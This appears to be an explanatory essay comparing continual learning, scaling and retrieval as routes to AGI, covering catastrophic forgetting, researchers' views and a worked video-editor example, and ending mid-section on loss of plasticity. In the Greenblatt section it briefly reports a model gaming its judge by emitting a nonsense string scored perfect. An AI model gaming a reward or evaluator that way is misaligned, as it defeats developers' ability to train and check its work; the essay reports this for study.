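# Continual learning, scaling and retrieval as routes to artificial general intelligence

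## The three routes and what separates them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, rather than one task such as chess or translation. Most discussion of how to reach it now starts from large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about what, if anything, these models lack. Some think a model must keep learning after its release, as an employee does on the job. Others expect larger and longer training to be enough, even though the resulting model never changes. A third group thinks an unchanging model with access to a good store of notes and records already learns in the sense that matters. All three views start from the fact that companies finish training these models before people use them.

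### How developers build and release a model

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it returns a probability for every token that might come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. The training program calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process on more text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) reports that the training data for Claude Opus 5 includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

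Post-training follows, and much of it is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model produces attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The ratings may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains to such post-training techniques, but adds that more computing power for the initial training still helps. The newest flagship models are trained the same way. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and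 alignment.

Then the developer releases the model, and its weights stop changing. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company does not update the weights of an existing model and releases improved versions under new names. The software around the model, such as its safety filters, can still change, so small shifts in behaviour do not prove that the weights have changed. The next version does not have to be built from the last one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. Telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as the AI news publication Transformer points out in *Teaching AI to learn*.

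### Where a system can keep a lesson

Suppose a user corrects a model on Monday and the correction would be useful on Friday. Until then, the system can keep the correction in the context window, in external memory or in the weights.

The context window is the text and other input that a model can take into account at one time. Models can get better at a task by using material in the window, which researchers call in-context learning. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes this happening when he co-writes an essay with a model (Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*). The model's suggestions are bad for about four paragraphs, but they become good after he rewrites a paragraph from scratch and shows it the result. The model loses this improvement when the session ends.

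External memory consists of notes, files and records that outlast the session. The harness, the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context, writes them and reads them back. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is drawing on chat information in a separate database, according to Transformer. The harness must place retrieved information in the context window before the model can use it, so the window limits how much the model can use at once, however large the store is.

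A lesson stored in the weights does not need to be retrieved and takes up no room in the context window. It is also extremely compressed. Patel calculates the compression for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, in a follow-up essay, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Each token in the context adds 320 kilobytes to the model's working memory. Training stored what the model learned from 15 trillion tokens in 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, which is about 0.075 bits per token, or some 35 million times less. The weights therefore cannot hold a transcript of everything the model read. Patel thinks this kind of compression helps a learner generalise.

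One formula covers all three places. It comes from the CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents. With its subscripts dropped, the rule is:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The symbol θ stands for the weights, and s for the state the system keeps outside them. The experience e is whatever the system has to learn from, such as a record of its actions, their results and any feedback. The update procedure U takes all three and returns new weights θ′ and a new state s′. For a frozen model, one whose weights do not change between its release and the next version, the rule becomes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′). When the CLE Team models an agent at work, s includes the current context, memories and saved skills. It therefore covers two of the three places where the system can store what it learns, and it matters how long a change in s lasts. Hou,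 Zhang and colleagues (2026) make persistence the test of learning after release in their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*. Using more computing power on a single question may improve a model's answer, but it usually leaves the system unchanged.

The routes differ in whether θ changes after release and whether s carries over between sessions. On the continual-learning route, θ changes in response to what the system encounters in use, whatever happens to s. On the scaling route, θ is fixed and s changes only within a session. The model adapts as its context window fills, but the next session starts from the same point as the last. It improves between sessions only when the developer supplies a new θ, trained with more computing power on more data and more tasks. The retrieval and memory route also keeps θ fixed, but s carries over, so a correction made on Monday is still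 stored when a session begins on Friday.

Some sources use "continual learning" more loosely. The CLE Team and Hou and colleagues both include lasting changes to the harness, while the Dwarkesh Podcast essay reserves the phrase for weights that change through deployment. The narrower usage is better for comparing the routes, because under the broader one the memory route already counts as continual learning and much of the disagreement becomes a matter of definition.

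Even on the narrow usage, frequent retraining makes the distinction less clear. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on its users' behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result for regressions and ships it. Cursor has also reported that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version of Tab, its model for suggesting edits, and collect the data for the next training step. Each version is frozen while it serves users, but with a five-hour cycle θ can change about thirty times a week in response to use. Anthropic (2026) says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include users' feedback and data that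 users have explicitly permitted for training, so an ordinary release can also learn a little from deployment, though much later.

The speed of the cycle is thus a matter of degree, and whose experience goes into it makes a sharper difference. Tab uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn one thing, which edits people accept. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, no known model learns different things for different users. A firm that corrects a model trained on all its users' feedback gets back something closer to the average of everyone's corrections. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would narrow the gap between a firm's corrections and what its model learns.

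### Catastrophic forgetting

Letting θ change after every session, for every customer, would make the model harder to control. A model that updated on all the feedback it received would be easy to corrupt, as Transformer notes, and even well-meaning users might gradually undo its original training. The older reason not to do it is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on something new tends to lose earlier abilities quickly and drastically.

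For example, a model with two weights might predict w1·x1 + w2·x2. Task A maps the input (1, 1) to 2, which the weights (1, 1) solve exactly. Task B maps (1, 0) to 0, but with those weights the model outputs 1, so it needs training.

Gradient descent, the standard method, changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. In task B the second input is 0, so w2 never changes. With a step size of one half, w1 goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.25, and approaches 0. Training converges to (0, 1), which solves task B but lowers the model's answer to task A from 2 to 1.

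The loss was avoidable, because the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks. Task A only requires that the weights add up to 2, and task B only requires that w1 = 0. Training on task B alone cannot find this solution, because task B's data has no bearing on w2. If training instead alternates between the tasks, one step on B and then one on A, with the same step size, the weights are (0.75, 1.25) after one round, about (0.56, 1.44) after two, and about (0.06, 1.94) after ten, approaching (0, 2).

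The point about two weights also holds for large networks. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) stress that a network that forgets its first task when it learns two in sequence can learn both when the training mixes them. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, but it lacks the first task's data while it trains on the second.

Simply protecting the old weights is a poor fix. Holding w1 at 1 preserves task A but makes task B impossible to learn, because task B's answer depends on w1 alone. This is a crude example of a trade-off that van de Ven and colleagues describe, in which methods that reduce forgetting often make it harder to learn anything new.

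In 1986, Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that even a little training on new data caused drastic forgetting in simple networks. McCloskey and Cohen called it "catastrophic" because people forget much less under similar conditions. Van de Ven and colleagues report that companies therefore tend to retrain entire networks from scratch at intervals, on old and new data together, despite the expense. Milder remedies exist, such as mixing a sample of old data into the new, but how well they work on large models has to be tested by experiment. The two-weight example explains why forgetting happens but gives no estimate of how much a large model would forget.

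External memory avoids the problem. If the weights stay at (1, 1) and a separate note records that (1, 0) should give 0, the system gets both tasks right. But the note doesn't cover the input (2, 0), so the system falls back on its weights and gives 2, whereas the weights (0, 2) give 0, in keeping with task B. A language model that reads a note can do better, since it can often extend a written rule to a new case. Much of the disagreement between believers in frozen models and doubters is about how far it can do so.

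### Two ambiguous words: "path" and "AGI"

Someone who calls a route the most likely path to AGI may mean that it is necessary, so no system will reach AGI without it. They may mean that it is sufficient, so pursuing it far enough will produce AGI without anything else. Or they may mean that it will reach AGI first, which depends on money and effort as well as on whether the route can work in principle.

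People in this debate switch between the three meanings without much warning. Patel argues that continual learning is needed when he writes that models without it cannot work as actual employees. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes the AI companies' opposing bet that training on millions of checkable tasks will more or less amount to AGI, which is a claim of sufficiency. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, making a similar claim that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems". Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, also in Transformer, predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026. This is a claim about when one ingredient will arrive, and it does not imply that AGI will follow.

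Only some of these claims conflict. If AGI requires weight updates after release, then scaling with fixed weights cannot be sufficient, and either Patel or the companies must be wrong. But two routes could each be sufficient, in which case neither would be necessary and the only remaining dispute would be which is faster. An ingredient can also be necessary and arrive early without producing AGI by itself. Cursor, for example, already retrains on usage data several times a day. One route may also lead into another. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay sketches a sequence in which reinforcement learning produces an agent good enough for real work, and its weights then keep being updated from the experience it gains there.

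"AGI" is equally ambiguous, which is one reason why claims that it has already arrived are hard to settle. It can mean a system that does most cognitive work, which is tested by its output, or a system that can learn any such work, which is tested by how it handles a job its training did not cover. Hou and colleagues lean towards the second meaning, since they see the path to AGI in agents that keep improving after deployment and not merely in stronger static models. Patel forecasts the two separately, giving one date for an AI that can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish and a later one for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

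The choice of reading settles part of the dispute before any evidence is considered. Under the first reading, a frozen model could qualify if its training had covered enough of the work that people do. The second reading requires some learning after release. It doesn't require the weights to change, because a frozen model with a growing s also learns, in a sense. Whether s can hold enough is an empirical question.

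The two readings may also be more similar than they seem. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become net productive. If so, much cognitive work requires learning on the job, and a system that cannot acquire what a new employee learns in those months, by whatever means, will fall short on output too.

### A video editor hired for six months

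Patel's test of learning on the job is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands a client's preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He writes that his human editors became very good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking hard about what worked, without anyone having to build them a training environment for each part of the job.

Suppose a firm that publishes a weekly interview show uses a model as its editor for 26 weeks. Each week the editor receives ten hours of raw footage and returns a finished cut. The producer sends comments, and data on where viewers stopped watching arrives later. Some of what the editor has to learn is easy to write down, such as how guests' names should appear on screen. It is harder to write down how long a silence after a difficult question can last before it becomes awkward. Some lessons also become outdated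 when the firm switches from long episodes to short clips in the fourth month, which makes many of its earlier instructions wrong.

On the scaling route, the firm would have to fit the job into the context window. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts an hour of video at around one million tokens, so 26 weeks of footage would come to about 260 million. In early 2026, Transformer put the larger windows at one to two million tokens, so the footage would not fit. The producer's comments on it would fit easily, since at a thousand words a week they would total 26,000 words.

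On the memory route, the harness would store the comments, a style guide and the past cuts, and retrieve whatever seemed relevant to each new episode. On the continual-learning route, a weekly training run would change the model's weights, and the firm would have to deal with forgetting. After twenty weeks of interviews, the editor might have lost some of its skill at cutting trailers. If the developer released a better model in the fifth month, a firm on the memory route could give it the stored notes the same day. On the continual-learning route, the firm could not transfer the weight changes so easily and would probably have to repeat the training on the new model.

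At the end of the 26 weeks, the firm can compare the system's work with that of a human editor who started on the same day, to judge whether it should have hired the person. It can also compare the work with what the same model produced in its first week on similar footage, to see whether the system has learned anything, since a system that is good in the sixth month may have been just as good in the first.

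## The case that models must keep learning after release

Patel's argument implies that if the interview show used a frozen model, the model's cuts would be about as good in the 26th week as in the first. He has made the argument in three essays over a year. The two from 2025 are mainly about what a firm cannot teach a model, and the one from June 2026 is about what developers fail to learn from firms.

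### What users cannot teach

Writing on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site in June 2025, Patel began with his own attempts to hand over podcast work to language models. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips worth posting and help him write essays. These are short, self-contained text tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. A new employee might also start at five, but the model did not improve with practice. Rewording the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each session, produced nothing like the improvement he saw in people. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small efficiencies with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

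Patel compares using a model to teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. In his analogy, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new student who has never held the instrument. No student will learn to play Charlie Parker this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks users are in this teacher's position, because each session starts with a model that has read the notes but never practiced.

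The analogy is a little unfair to models. Playing the saxophone takes control of breath and fingers, which nobody learns by reading, whereas much office work consists of text, and a language model can act on a written rule far more readily than a child can. The argument therefore needs examples of office work where written rules are not enough. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives one from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objects that the answer depends on how that laboratory prepares its slides, so a custom training run would cost more than it saved, and the next small task would need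 another one. He says a worker does a hundred things a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, and that these change from one day to the next.

Patel also sees a contradiction in what AI companies spend money on. They pay for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice settings with a scoring procedure, to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. The problem is more obvious in robotics. People need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough, yet developers still go into a thousand homes to collect data on folding laundry.

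This dilemma is weaker than it looks. A company could expect models to learn Excel on the job and still prefer to teach it once before release, so that each copy doesn't have to relearn it for each customer. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that most jobs also need skills specific to one company. That is a good reply, but it concedes part of the dilemma, because heavy spending on common skills is then weak evidence of how near AGI is.

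He is also unconvinced that firms are simply slow to adopt new technology. He repeats the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly. A model with human abilities should fit in even faster, since it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the employer would already know how good it was. Slow adoption outside coding does suggest that the models of 2025 lacked something, but it doesn't show that they lacked the ability to learn on the job, because firms would be just as hesitant about a model that made too many mistakes.

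### What a summary leaves out

Models can write notes for themselves, but Patel had found such notes unreliable. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarises a long session so that work can continue. According to Patel's June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, it would often then undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary omitted the reason for it. He expected summaries to be more brittle outside software, where less of the work is text.

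In Patel's example from Claude Code, one more sentence in the summary would have preserved the lost reason. The interview editor's sense of how long a silence can last is harder to preserve, because there may be no sentence that captures it. Patel's example doesn't show that notes are insufficient, since only the harder kind of loss can show that.

### The experience that developers discard

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel turns to what developers lose when their models don't learn from use. Use reveals how organisations work, what they want from a model and which mistakes it tends to make. He calls this the most valuable information a model could learn from. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and complains that this computation does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares the model to a brilliant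 graduate student who gets more and more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship. He thinks this kind of experience is the only adequate source of training data for work that nobody can simulate, such as winning an election.

Cursor retrains Composer often, so "discard" is too strong a word for what it does. But Cursor has an unusually clear signal, because a programmer either keeps an edit or removes it. A lawyer who uses a model to draft an argument may not learn for months whether the argument worked, and may never tell the model. The record of that session contains plenty of information, but a developer can't use it for training without some way to judge what went well.

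### Pooling lessons across copies

Patel expects models to become suddenly more valuable once they can learn on the job, because copies of a model can work in many jobs at once. Unlike human workers, the copies could merge what they had learned, so one system would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel thinks this system might become a superintelligence in practice without any further advance in algorithms, and he calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the suggestion that specialised agents could do different jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model. The developer would then train the central model in batches to reproduce what the agents can now do, a process called distillation.

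A rough calculation shows what pooling adds. If a useful lesson comes up in a fraction p of consulting projects, the chance that at least one of N agents meets it, with one project each, is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a lesson comes up once in a thousand projects, an agent working on one project has a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering it. The chance that at least one agent encounters it is 63 per cent with a thousand agents, 86 per cent with two thousand and 95 per cent with three thousand, so the second thousand adds 23 points and the third only 9. If the lesson comes up once in a million projects, a thousand agents have only a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering it, while a million have a 63 per cent chance. A very large fleet is therefore worthwhile only if many valuable lessons are that rare. Patel doubts that they are, at least in consulting, and suspects that the gains will follow a power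 law in the number of copies, with each additional copy worth less than the one before. He also expects rival companies to work out and copy any early breakthrough, so he does not predict a runaway lead for the first company to make one.

The macrophage example is in tension with this prediction, because what a model learns about one laboratory's slides is of little use to a copy in another. The more a job depends on local knowledge, the stronger the case for learning on the job, but the less the copies can pool. Most jobs presumably mix local and general lessons, but Patel doesn't estimate the proportions, and the size of the jump he predicts depends on them.

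### What Sutskever, Karpathy and Hassabis think is missing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, was cautious about pooling when he discussed it with Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He thought wide deployment of fast learners could bring very rapid economic growth, but he wouldn't guess how rapid, because the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

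Sutskever agrees that continual learning matters, but he thinks the fundamental problem is generalisation, the ability to carry a lesson over to a new situation. He describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when he points out the second. To explain how such a model can also do well on hard tests, he imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that companies unintentionally make this worse by designing training tasks that look like the tests.

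People need less training than models do. Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why a teenager learns to drive in ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. But he argues that it can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, because these skills are too recent. He infers that people have a better general method of learning. He believes machines could use it too, though he allowed that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. He declined to describe how machines would use it, so listeners can't check his proposal.

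Given this diagnosis, Sutskever would try to build a superintelligence that is like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. He points out that no human can do every job, and that people get by because they keep learning. His view matches the reading of AGI as a system that can learn any job. His argument also suggests that continual learning would take more than updating today's models every night with today's methods, which would produce something like a student who had practised for even more hours.

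Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that nobody would yet hire a model as an intern (*Andrej Karpathy*). His reasons included a lack of continual learning, too little intelligence and poor use of computers. He compared the missing learning process to sleep. During the day a person builds up something like a context window, and at night the brain seems to distil some of it into lasting knowledge. Models have no such phase, but Karpathy imagines one in which a model reviews what happened, generates practice material from it and trains on that. Each person might have their own LoRA, a small set of trainable weights that adjusts a large model while leaving its original weights unchanged.

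Karpathy points out that if a model reflects on the same chapter of a book ten times, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same. Similarly, he says that ChatGPT knows about three jokes. When a model trains on too much of its own output, that output becomes even less varied and the model gets worse. Karpathy regards how to keep the practice material varied without it becoming nonsense as an open research problem.

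Another of Karpathy's examples complicates Patel's case. While building nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, Karpathy wrote his own routine for keeping eight processors in step. The coding models kept trying to put back the standard component he had deliberately left out. They failed because patterns learned in training overrode the code they had been given, so remembering more between sessions would not have helped much. Karpathy would like models to hold less knowledge in their weights, keeping a "cognitive core" of reasoning skills and looking up most facts. He sides with Patel on skills but leans towards external memory for facts.

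Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is more committed to existing models. In January 2026 he told the journalist Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, and he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows and long-term planning as candidates. He considers learning almost the defining feature of general intelligence. He called Google's newly launched Personal Intelligence feature "baby steps" because, ideally, the model itself would change over time instead of just having a user's data put in its context window. He said nobody had worked out how to do this beyond games, where DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own play, and he was unsure whether that technique would work in the messier real world.

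When the podcaster Harry Stebbings asked why models lacked continual learning, Hassabis answered that nobody had worked out how to add new learning to a system that had taken months to train, according to a transcript by Versolexis. He too mentioned sleep, in which the brain replays the day's memories and fits some of them into what it already knows. But he suggested that inconsistency might be one of the biggest problems, since models can fail at elementary questions when someone rewords them. Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* reports that he made the same complaint in New Delhi in February 2026. By October he had brought his forecast for AGI forward, but 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that DeepMind still had technical limits to overcome.

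All three men believe that something like continual learning is missing, but none of them treats it as the only gap. Patel likewise expects companies to make real progress on continual learning and then find that they need something else as well to automate all knowledge work. Hassabis and Sutskever had a commercial interest in the view that progress needs new ideas, because both were running companies that advertised their ability to find them.

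### A score of zero for long-term memory

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI systems with people across a list of mental abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. The systems scored effectively zero on long-term memory storage, according to the blog post *Continual Learning*, because they couldn't update their weights after deployment and had no structured control over an external memory. Retrieval could create only an illusion of memory.

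How much a zero matters depends on how one combines the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues take an ordinary average, and Fourati (2025) objected that this ignores how abilities depend on one another. Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and zero on a tenth. Its ordinary average is 81 per cent, which looks close to human. Fourati's alternative builds on the generalised mean, which raises each score to a power, averages the results and then reverses the power. With a power of one half, the same system gets 73 per cent, and its result falls to zero as the power approaches zero. Lower powers suit anyone who agrees with Patel that a brilliant worker who retains nothing is of limited use.

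The score of zero applies to systems from October 2025, not to models released in 2026. The first reason for it still holds, because ordinary releases still have fixed weights. The second has weakened because agents now write and reread their own notes, and anyone reassessing the systems would have to decide whether those notes count. Even a higher score would not amount to continual learning, as the blog post points out, because storing an experience is different from learning from it. Its example is a household robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A simple log would solve that problem, but to learn from experience the robot would also have to notice that the plants by the window dry out faster.

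### Greenblatt's reply: a gap of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, but disputed Patel's claim that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He guesses that workers mostly learn by noticing when something has gone well or badly, from a colleague's reaction or the result itself, and adjusting. A model could do the same through reinforcement learning. Today's models would do this less well because they are weaker at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but both weaknesses are shrinking.

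Karpathy's experience suggests that the first weakness may be hard to fix. He told Patel about a model trained on mathematics problems, with a second model as its judge. Its scores suddenly became perfect, but its solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string the judge had never encountered and rated at 100 per cent. Developers can teach the judge to reject that string, but the new judge will have other blind spots. The formula for pooled lessons also applies here. If one attempt in a thousand hits a blind spot, the chance of finding it is 1 per cent in ten attempts and 63 per cent in a thousand. Once an attempt finds it, training makes that kind of attempt more common. A judge good enough to check one piece of work may therefore be too weak to train against for months.

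According to the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, models in training learn from each example a millionth as efficiently as humans do. That figure is more rhetorical than measured, but even a thousandfold gap would matter to a firm that can offer only a few hundred corrections. Greenblatt expects developers to get around the problem by using more computing power and more practice environments, and by having a model learn something once and use it in every copy.

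Greenblatt also thinks that AI will probably automate AI research before it matches top human learners. His reason is that a model that learned as efficiently as the best people, for the same computation, would be vastly superhuman almost at once. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations and expected training runs of 10^27 before long, which is over 3,000 lifetimes. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* argued in another reply that automated researchers would then solve continual learning quickly. Patel finds this very implausible, because a system without a child's ability to learn would have to discover an algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century. But people can build abilities they lack, as programmers have done by writing chess programs that beat them. Patel's objection holds if research itself depends on the kind of judgement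 that builds up over years of experiments, which is still an open question.

Some of Greenblatt's more practical points have held up better than others. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already handle Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had turned this into an easy product. Cursor's retraining supports the first claim for coding, where feedback is plentiful. He also noted that models still did worse at software engineering than people given three hours, too little time for a lack of on-the-job learning to explain the gap. Since he made that point in June 2025, coding models have taken on much longer tasks, which are more likely to require learning along the way.

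### Shallow adaptation and deep skill

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI forecasting, accepts that continual learning is coming but thinks people use the term for two different achievements. One is adapting to a situation, as if the model had a very long context window that didn't degrade. A model working at a firm would know its clients and remember last month's decisions. The other is developing a deep skill that the model's training never covered, as a new employee does after the first day. In Nesov's view, pretraining gives models broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives them depth in skills that developers choose in advance. Depth in an obscure local skill would need reinforcement learning aimed at that skill, which a deployed model would have to set up for itself.

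Nesov expects shallow adaptation to come first, partly because it costs less. A server saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights together, and it would lose much of that saving if every user had a complete model of their own. It keeps most of the saving if only perhaps a hundredth of the weights change for each user, as with LoRA. He thinks the first products sold as continual learning will work this way. They could spread AI through the economy and alarm the public without bringing AGI much closer.

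Nesov and Patel both expect an early, broken version of continual learning, but they differ over how useful it would be. Many of the failures Patel complains about, such as models forgetting his style between sessions, are shallow in Nesov's sense, so modest progress could fix them and make models much easier to employ. The jump in value that Patel predicts from pooling what copies learn requires copies that acquire new skills, because pooled facts about a thousand firms' clients would not produce a superintelligence.

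### What this route would do for the video editor

Each week, the AI editing the interview show would turn the producer's comments and the viewing data into practice examples and train on them, adjusting a small set of weights specific to that show. After two months, it might leave the right amount of silence after a difficult question without consulting a note, as Patel's human editors do.

Whether the model could learn to judge silences as the producer does depends on how many corrections it needs. At twenty comments a week, the producer gives 520 corrections in 26 weeks, and perhaps thirty concern silences. A person might need five. A model that needed thousands would not have learned by the end of the contract unless it could make up the difference with practice. To practice, it would need a reliable way to tell a good silence from an awkward one without asking the producer. Copies working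 on hundreds of other interview shows could pool what they learn about when viewers generally lose patience, which would leave only this producer's taste to learn from the 520 corrections.

With the shallow version of continual learning that Nesov expects first, the editor would get guests' names right and stop repeating mistakes the producer had already pointed out. When the firm switched to short clips in the fourth month, the editor would pick up the new format if its developer had trained it to make clips. Otherwise, it would remember every comment about its clips but still make poor ones.

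## The case for learning from experience instead of human text

Patel and Karpathy want models first trained on human text to keep learning after release. Richard Sutton would not start with human text. He wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto and shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern field. In the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Patel summarises Sutton's view that no amount of scaling will make language models learn on the job. Sutton expects that an architecture that can do so will need no special training phase and will make today's models obsolete. Two of his former students, Khurram Javed and David Silver, hold similar views, and all three now work at start-ups trying to build such systems.

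### Data that people have not written

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", published in April 2025, Silver and Sutton urged developers to rely less on human knowledge and more on what agents learn by acting, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. These agents would adapt to their surroundings over months or years, using world models, which are internal simulations that predict the results of an action. Silver and Sutton also predicted that experience would eventually supply far more data than people have supplied, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

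Part of the argument for learning from experience is that people have written only a limited amount of text. The rest is that a model trained to predict this text can learn much of what people know, but gets no data on things nobody has tried.

Games are the best evidence that learning from human data puts a ceiling on ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, began with only the rules and random play, and became stronger. Silver worked on both. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. But Go suits this method unusually well, because the rules never change, a program can play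 millions of games against itself, and every game has a clear winner.

### The big world hypothesis

Javed argues that agents should learn constantly because of what he calls the big world hypothesis. In a talk at Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, he defined it as the idea that the world is often so much larger than the agent that the agent could not represent the best behaviour even with unlimited data. Sutton thinks this is obvious, because the world contains many other agents. He said in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that an agent therefore has to use severe approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

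A simple curve shows what the agent gains by adjusting. Suppose the world is y = x² for x between 0 and 10, and the agent can store only one straight line. Even the best line is off by 12.5 at some points. If the agent instead fits a line to the stretch of length 1 around its current position, the largest error is 0.125. (The best line's largest error on a stretch of length L is L²/8.) The agent has to fit a new line whenever it moves on, however much data it has. An agent with enough capacity to store ten lines could fit them all in advance and never learn again. The hypothesis therefore matters only if the world stays far larger than any model that companies can build. Javed is sure that it will, because he thinks there are infinitely many things to learn.

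The curve also doesn't show whether the agent should keep its current line in its weights or in a note. Javed accepts that some of what an agent learns can go in its context, but thinks the weights must change as well. He points to people who lose proprioception, the sense of how the body is positioned. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. The brain has replaced something that had been true for 20 years and that much else depended on. A note would not supply this skill, though much of what an office worker learns is shallower.

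Sutton and Javed also reject synthetic data, training material generated by software, which is the AI companies' main answer to a shortage of human text. Javed objects that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Experts would have to work out the right data to teach a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, whereas a drone that learned from experience could use its own flights. One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, pointed out that newer self-driving companies have trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had to keep finding and correcting the places where the simulator differed from real roads, and that an agent should learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His reply would be much weaker if AI systems learned to build and repair simulators for one another. Sutton's objection would still apply, because he thinks any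 simulator is tiny compared with the world and can't reproduce the wear in a robot's motors, let alone another person's thoughts.

### Loss of plasticity

An agent that keeps revising its weights needs a network that can still learn new tasks after years of training. Standard networks tend to lose this ability, called plasticity. This loss is separate from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at tasks it has already learned.

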